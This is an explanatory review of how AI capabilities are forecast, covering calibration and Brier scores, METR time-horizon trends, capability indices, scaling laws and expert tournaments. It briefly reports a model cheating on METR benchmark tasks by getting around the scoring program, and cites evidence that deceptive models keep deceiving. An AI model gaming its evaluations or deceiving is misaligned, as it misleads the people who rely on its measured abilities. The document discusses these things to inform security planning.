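# Can AI's Capabilities and Effects on Society Be Forecast, and How Should Speculation Count in Security Planning?

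## What is being predicted, and what makes a prediction credible

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences for work, public life and security. Forecasters extend measured trends, survey researchers, run prediction markets, model the supply of computing power and write scenarios. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants were already being polled about future progress at the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, where AI research began. Government departments now use such work to test their policies.

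Security planners have to commit money before anyone can observe the threat, because defences against an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pathogen take time to fund, build and staff. Early action may be wasted, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Defence ministries have long worked this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that military planners argue about how likely a conflict over Taiwan is and prepare for one anyway. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND Corporation review; its four authors directed, checked and revised it.) This precedent justifies preparing under uncertainty, but it does not help planners choose among the many different kinds of claims about AI that compete for the same budget.

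### Forecast, speculation and scenario

A forecast is a claim about the future that is precise enough to check, usually with a date and a probability. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and concluded that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997, which one did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception in the poor record of AI predictions. They suggest it succeeded because chess had an accepted measure of strength, while most AI predictions were about something like "machine intelligence", for which no measure existed.

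Speculation is a claim about what could happen that goes beyond what present evidence supports. One example is rapid takeoff, an idea that goes back to a 1960s essay by the mathematician I. J. Good. If AI systems could do most of the work of AI research, each generation would speed up the development of the next, and years of progress might happen in months or weeks, perhaps inside one laboratory before outsiders noticed. Part of this is observable. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that AI systems were already helping with code, experiment design and literature review. Theidea that more automation would lead to much faster progress is speculative, and they note that growing automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

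A scenario is a description of a possible future, not necessarily a likely one, that planners use to test their plans. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. In "Slow Burn", progress slows, few organisations adopt AI deeply, and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race one another. The scenarios have no probabilities attached because they were not chosen for their likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-five chance. For the office's first set, in 2023, the team started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 set uses the same method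 with six uncertainties. The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so that departments can test their own responses against them.

The kind of claim a planner is looking at depends on what the author commits to, not on the subject matter. Takeoff appears in two of these three examples, and it could appear in the third. If someone gave a 30% chance that AI systems would do more than half of the research work at a named laboratory by the end of 2028, and said how to measure that share, that would be a forecast.

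### Capability, deployment and societal change

Many disputes about dates arise because people are predicting different things. Most often they are predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define roughly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They separate three targets. The first is the existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workflows include it. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or international politics become large enough to measure. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

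A 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite shows the size of the gap. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Some of that 69-year difference must come from wording, since rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. But full automation also requires employers to hand the work over to machines.

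A prediction that AI will gain a capability can be right even if predictions about its use and its effects on society are wrong, because use and effects depend on additional conditions. For example, a laboratory demonstration is enough to confirm a forecast that, by a given date, an AI agent will be able to carry out a network intrusion of a stated difficulty without human help. Criminals will use that capability only if they have access to the system, which the developer may restrict, and a reason to prefer it to methods that already work. Losses will rise across the economy only if attackers gain more from it than defenders, who may have the same tool. A planner who treats the laboratory result as a forecast of national losses is assuming that all these conditions will be met.

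The opposite mistake is to wait for effects on society before responding to a dangerous capability, which can do harm long before it is widely used. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures follow capabilities, while labour policy can respond to effects already visible in the market. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

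### Reference classes, randomness and ignorance

A planner would ordinarily estimate how long the gap between capability and societal change will last by looking at a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. The estimate depends almost entirely on which class the planner chooses. Electrification raised productivity across US manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases, but neither fits well. AI can be delivered over the internet, which electric motors could not, and signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around it.

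Some security questions have many past cases to draw on. Intrusions into computer networks, for example, happen often enough for analysts to count them and trace how they unfold. Other questions have few or no past cases, and the uncertainty is of a different kind. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness, the variation that remains even when one understands a system, from ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not understanding it. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one face is known to have a star, so the known support for a star is 1/6. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the possible support is 4/6.

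The roll is random in all three cases. The answers differ because of the hidden faces, and the 1/3 depends on an assumption about them that careful arithmetic can't check. If you could turn the die over, the three answers would be the same. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes much more from ignorance than from randomness, because future systems will interact with societies and states in ways that have no history of repeated events. He mentions evidence that models which behave deceptively continue to do so 85% of the time. That measured rate is useful, but we still don't know when a model would begin to deceive or how people would respond. Part of the trouble with estimates of AI catastrophe is that experts who make different assumptions about these unknowns will report different probabilities from the same evidence.

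The Government Office for Science goes further, claiming that deep uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This seems too strong, because data can gradually reduce the kind of ignorance Lohn describes. The claim is easier to defend if it means that the data will not arrive before the decision has to be made.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once the outcomes are known, forecasts can be scored in several standard ways, one of which is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability she uses, events she gives that probability happen about that often, so that events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but it is weak evidence of skill. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days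 and 0% on even days is calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day and has missed the pattern entirely. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, without knowing any meteorology.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, tells the two apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

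$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The first rain forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

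Always saying 50% therefore scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge. Always saying 80% scores better than that only if the events happen more than 65% of the time. If they happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.16. Over the long run, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe, because overstating or understating it worsens their expected score. A single result means little, because an 80% forecast that fails scores a bad 0.64, yet one in five such forecasts should fail even if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

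The score also barely distinguishes a forecaster who calls a rare event unlikely from one who calls it impossible, a difference that matters very much to a security planner. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) divides the score in the usual way into three parts: an error of calibration, a credit for resolution (how well the forecaster separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not), and a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of cases in which the event happened, the last term is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. It is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0099 for an event that happens once in a hundred cases. For the rarer event, a forecaster who always says 1% averages 0.0099, and one who always says "impossible" averages 0.0100. A low score on a list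 of unlikely events therefore proves almost nothing by itself, and scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare.

### Five tests

A planner can put five questions to any prediction about AI:

1. Can anyone check the claim?
2. Does its author have a record on similar questions?
3. Does it beat a simple baseline, such as "no change"?
4. Is the reasoning open to inspection?
5. Does it concern the outcome the planner cares about?

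A prediction can be checked only if two people with opposed views would judge its outcome the same way. A prediction platform that asks when AGI will arrive therefore has to write down concrete criteria, which tend to be narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by the term. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys. The first and fifth tests are therefore in tension, because making a claim easy to check can mean that it no longer addresses what worried the planner.

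A forecaster's record lends credibility mainly when it covers similar questions. Nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not yet arrived in a form that would settle the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that success in forecasting whether a system will pass a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are marked) by next year may not carry over to vaguer questions about events decades away. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a warning leads a government to build defences and the attack then fails, the forecaster's record suffers even though the warning was useful. Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a successful attack with and without a given defence, avoid some of this problem and are closer to what officials need for budget decisions.

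The baseline a forecast is compared with has to suit the question. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, compares each system with the market price on the same questions. If a system gives an event an 80% chance, the market gives it 60%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which counts as an advantage of 0.12 for the system. Where no market exists, the usual baseline is "no change", but AI moves so fast that this is easy to beat. "The recent trend continues" is a harder and fairer baseline.

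Open reasoning matters most when there is no track record to consult, because readers can still examine the argument. Models that derive AGI dates from computing power partly meet this standard because they state their assumptions. But estimates for some of those assumptions, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, span orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for errors in the code.

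Russell and Norvig's chess forecast does well on most of these tests. Anyone could check it, it was more accurate than predicting "no change", and its reasoning was a line on a graph, though one success is not enough to establish a track record. Whether it passed the fifth test depended on what the reader took it to predict. It was about chess, and a planner who treated it as a forecast of machine intelligence in general would have learned much less from it than it seemed to offer.

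Speculation usually fails the first two tests. It often has no date or measure, and its author can rarely point to earlier conjectures of the same sort that came true. Some people dismiss it for this reason. Schindler's *Speculation*, a review of Peter Achinstein's 2019 book of that name, describes a conservative view that scientists should not speculate at all, modeled on Newton's refusal to feign hypotheses, and a moderate view that allows speculation on conditions. Achinstein himself defines speculating, roughly, as putting forward an assumption as possibly true without knowing that there is evidence for it. In *Science & Speculation*, Currie (2021) objects that nearly every scientific result goes beyond its evidence to some degree, so this kind of definition gives little help in telling good speculation from bad. He would define speculation by its function, judging a speculative hypothesis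 by what it makes possible, such as a new line of inquiry, a link between separate findings, or a better-supported hypothesis later on.

The evidence-based definition is still safer for a planner, who has to know when a claim goes beyond the evidence. Currie's account is more useful for deciding whether such a claim is worth considering. In security it can be, because many harms from advanced AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved, and an analyst cannot estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has described. This reason is central to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that some people imagine the harms and others, working independently, estimate how likely they are and how much damage they would do.

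The takeoff conjecture shows what such work can yield. The conjecture itself has no date or measure, but it points to a quantity worth tracking, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. Sarma and colleagues propose that if this share passes 50%, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. Laboratories can measure the share, though outsiders cannot easily do so, and a forecaster can estimate the probability that it will pass 50% by a given date.

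## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capabilities

The most direct way to forecast an AI capability is to measure it in successive systems, draw a line through the results and extend the line. Russell and Norvig could do this for chess because players already had ratings. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer without supervision, had no comparable rating until March 2025, when METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's graph of time horizons with helping to start the campaign to slow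 AI development.

### From timed tasks to a date

The METR researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

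Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the term in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

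The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points from GPT-2 (2019, two seconds) to o3 (2025, 110 minutes) lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues put the interval at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. To extend the line from a known horizon $h_0$, one multiplies by two for every doubling time $d$ that passes:

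$$h(\Delta) = h_0 \cdot 2^{\Delta/d}$$

They extended the trend to 167 hours, a month of human working time, and got a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval assumes that the trend will not change and that the tasks resemble real work. They wrote that most of their actual uncertainty came from those two assumptions.

### Three forecasts from one measurement

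In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. It also gives three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go. The last two columns below project the horizon forward from Opus 4.5 using each doubling time.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
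|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

At the bottom row's doubling time of 88.6 days, the horizon doubles 4.12 times in a year. It grows by a factor of 2^4.12, or about 17.4, from 320 minutes to 93 hours. The choice of window changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold and moves the date of a one-month horizon by nearly a year and a half. Uncertainty in the starting point widens the range further, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. After a year, the slowest fit gives 10 hours if started from the bottom of that interval, and the fastest gives 211 hours if started from the top.

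There are too few data to determine which period the trend should be fitted to. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their fit for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models. A LessWrong forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that several different growth curves fit the points about equally well. The slope also depends on the tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

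Choosing a window therefore depends on a view about causes, and using the 89-day figure assumes that whatever changed in 2024 will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies could multiply their spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues say that automating AI research could instead speed the trend up.

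### What METR measured afterwards

The first results were above all three fitted lines. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the fits implied horizons of about 10, 8 and 7 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's estimate was about 12 hours. For April 2026 the fits implied about 15, 11 and 9 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, from that spring, a horizon of "at least 16 hours". These results favour the fastest fit only weakly, because the confidence intervals are wide and both models attempted the same tasks. Adding them hardly changed the long-run figures. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's doubling times, with data up to April 2026, as about 188 days for all models and 129 days since 2023.

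The Mythos figure is a lower bound. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR said the result was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

In June the measurement failed in a different way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The fits from Opus 4.5 implied horizons of 11, 17 and 28 hours by late June, so the model is either on the slowest trend line or more than nine times above the fastest, depending on how cheating is counted. A capability forecast needs a rule for such cases before the result comes in. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who needs the work done.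 A security planner might reasonably worry about a system that finds a way around the scoring program, but that is a different ability from the one the graph was meant to track.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at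 scoring philosophical arguments.

### A second trend: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend based on one suite of tasks inherits that suite's faults, so a second trend based on other tests is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Like METR's method, it borrows from the statistics of exams. If enough AI models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, even when some have taken only one of the two. The series can then continue after any one benchmark becomes too easy. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the score has no outside meaning. A planner can get some idea of the work involved from a horizon of five hours, but not from a score of 150.

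The index's growth sped up in 2024 and has since been steadier than the time horizon's. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score would have reached about 166 by September 2026, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 that month. The pace before April 2024 would have led to about 159. The more recent trend was again the better predictor, and most of the period it predicted came after its data ended.

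A METR investigation of Anthropic found less steady growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to the use of AI in research.

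The two findings are compatible because they cover different models. Epoch's frontier consists of the best public systems from all companies, while METR's figure covers one company's models, including some that had not been released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Outsiders who extrapolate from public data are therefore using older information than the companies have, which matters most to a planner trying to anticipate what a laboratory might already have.

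The 1.9 estimate is still weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

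### What computing power predicts

Both trends extrapolate results from dates alone. Another approach starts from what goes into a model. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that relate a model's performance to the compute, data and size behind it. The best-established ones predict loss, the model's average error when it guesses the next piece of a text. A common form is

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

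where $C$ is training compute, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with a real predictive signal, together with trends in compute and investment.

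Planners, however, need to know about particular abilities, which can progress very unevenly even while average error falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Someone who saw only the final success rate would report that an ability had appeared suddenly, although the error rate per step had fallen steadily. Measuring the steps helps in such cases, but an analyst has to know what they are. Trends in some abilities even reverse. According to GPT-4's developers, larger models had been getting worse at a test of whether they judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

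Compute also explains only part of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work by Ho and colleagues, the basis for the ECI, that attributes 0.30 units of annual growth in a capability index to software improvements and 0.27 to compute. Even a perfect forecast of compute would therefore leave slightly more than half of the growth unexplained. It would also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, if METR is right about the cause.

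### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly all of it, so that further progress no longer shows in the score. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR's suite came close in less than a year. The original version appeared in March 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. Locating the 50% point on the fitted curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, the result depends on those few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve, so small technical choices start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

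Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, METR has human timings for only five and uses estimates for the rest. Mid-length tasks are also few. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 between one and four hours, the range where the 2025 frontier lay, and notes that their subjects are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The timings are also biased, because METR discards failed attempts and only about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who would have needed longest tend to give up, the recorded lengths are too short and the models' horizons are understated.

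Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since the fitting does not use release dates. But they see no reason to expect the straight line to hold for tasks longer than today's. If the curve had another flat stretch, the horizon would jump without a comparable gain in ability.

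That problem has already affected one forecast on a small scale. The Think Fast project measured how long a task models can do without writing out their intermediate reasoning. Using data to April 2026, it gave a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end is about twice the level forecast for 2028. The exact size of the error is unclear because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which makes the fitted curve less suitable.

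Flawed benchmarks distort a trend in less obvious ways. Kwa and colleagues checked their result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests hold down the highest scores, while leaked problems inflate scores, so it is unclear what the 70-day doubling time measured.

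### From half the time to reliable work

A horizon of 320 minutes measures the human labour a model can replace, as one of the original paper's main authors explains in a note (METR, 2026). It does not measure how long the model itself runs, though people easily misread it as the time an AI can work alone. The figure is for a 50% chance of success. In the 2025 paper, horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If that ratio holds for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon is between 53 and 80 minutes.

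The gap may be much larger for higher reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent that is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would halve each time the task grew longer by one 50% horizon, $h$, so it would be $2^{-t/h}$ for a task of length $t$. Under that assumption, a model with a 320-minute horizon could complete only tasks of less than five minutes with 99% reliability. The data are not good enough to check this, because Kwa and colleagues could not measure even the 95% horizon with confidence.

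How much this matters depends on who is using the system. A hospital cannot use software that fails half the time. A criminal who can easily try again might accept it, since three attempts at even odds would succeed at least once in 88% of cases if the attempts were independent. But repeated attempts by the same model are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected under independence. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so retrying helps an attacker less than the 88% figure suggests.

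The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. When Kwa and colleagues tried models on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched the contractors' times. A task of 320 minutes on this scale could take an experienced maintainer 18 minutes to about an hour. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence that it reasons like a scientist. By the same standard, METR's horizon supports claims about well-specified software tasks that a program can mark.

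A forecaster can accept all of this and still trust the slope of the trend if ability at messy work improves at the same rate from a lower level. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this when they rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones.

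Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph imply, so the gap between the measured and extrapolated lengths is widening. His evidence has a great advantage over a benchmark because it comes from actual work, but it covers only a few months. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as the tools improve, which would hide some of the progress. If his finding holds over a longer period, it will count against using the graph to forecast effects on real research, even if the graph still predicts benchmark results correctly.

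### Why a rough line is still useful

The best argument for extrapolation is that when a quantity doubles regularly, even a large error in its measured level moves the forecast date relatively little. Suppose METR's horizons are ten times too long for the work a planner cares about. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it delays the forecast date by less than two years if horizons double every 207 days, and by about ten months if they double every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they say that their conclusion would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. But the argument applies only to errors in level. If horizons grow more slowly on real work, as Naam believes, the forecast's error increases every year.

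The usual alternative to extending a trend line is someone's judgement, which can also be wrong. In early 2025 there were plausible arguments that larger training runs would produce a jump in ability. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls that this could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month, and METR measured its horizon at 138 minutes. Extending the 207-day doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February gives 97 minutes, which is clearly closer than eight hours. But METR has since revised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, which puts both forecasts off by a factor of about 2.2.

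A few months later, a forecast based on judgement erred in the other direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes what its author predicted in January 2026, which was a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that horizon, and the author concluded that the prediction had been too low. Extrapolating the faster recent trend would have been more accurate.

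A planner can often use the trend lines without deciding which is right. A defence that takes two years to build, if started in January 2026, would be ready before AI reaches the 167-hour horizon on the slowest of METR's three fits, but too late on the other two.

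## Expert, crowd and scenario predictions checked against outcomes

For many questions in security planning, nobody has the series of measurements needed to draw a trend line. Planners then rely on the judgement of specialists, people with good forecasting records, or crowds whose answers they average. Some of these groups have now made enough predictions about AI, tied to specific dates, for researchers to score them. One of the largest exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

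### The 2022 tournament

The institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Together they faced 172 questions, some due in 2024 and others as late as 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of deliberation designed to reward persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

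The institute also experimented with paying bonuses to people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, so the researchers wanted to know whether understanding other people's views is an early sign that a forecaster is reliable.

They had also hoped that argument would bring the two groups closer, but few people changed their minds. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants blame the format. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. He also recalls struggling through notes that others had written in haste.

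By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI performance, including three on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group gave to what actually happened. The Brier scores treat each group as a single forecaster.

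| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.823 | 0.618 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.861 | 0.563 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.638 | 0.319 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.819 | 0.584 |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave the gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two scores are close because both probabilities were so low. A planner who relied on either forecast would have treated the result as a remote possibility.

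The four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because all four forecasts depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who was wrong about that was likely to miss all four, so it would be safer to count them as one large surprise.

### Whom to trust

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A planner therefore has good reason to prefer forecasts from either superforecasters or experts to a public poll, but little reason to choose one group over the other.

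The experts look better than the superforecasters on AI alone, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on green technology. Raising every forecast of technological progress because forecasters underestimated AI would have made the green technology forecasts worse.

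Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where judgement can add little. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. Still, a planner can reasonably ask any expert who departs from a trend to explain why.

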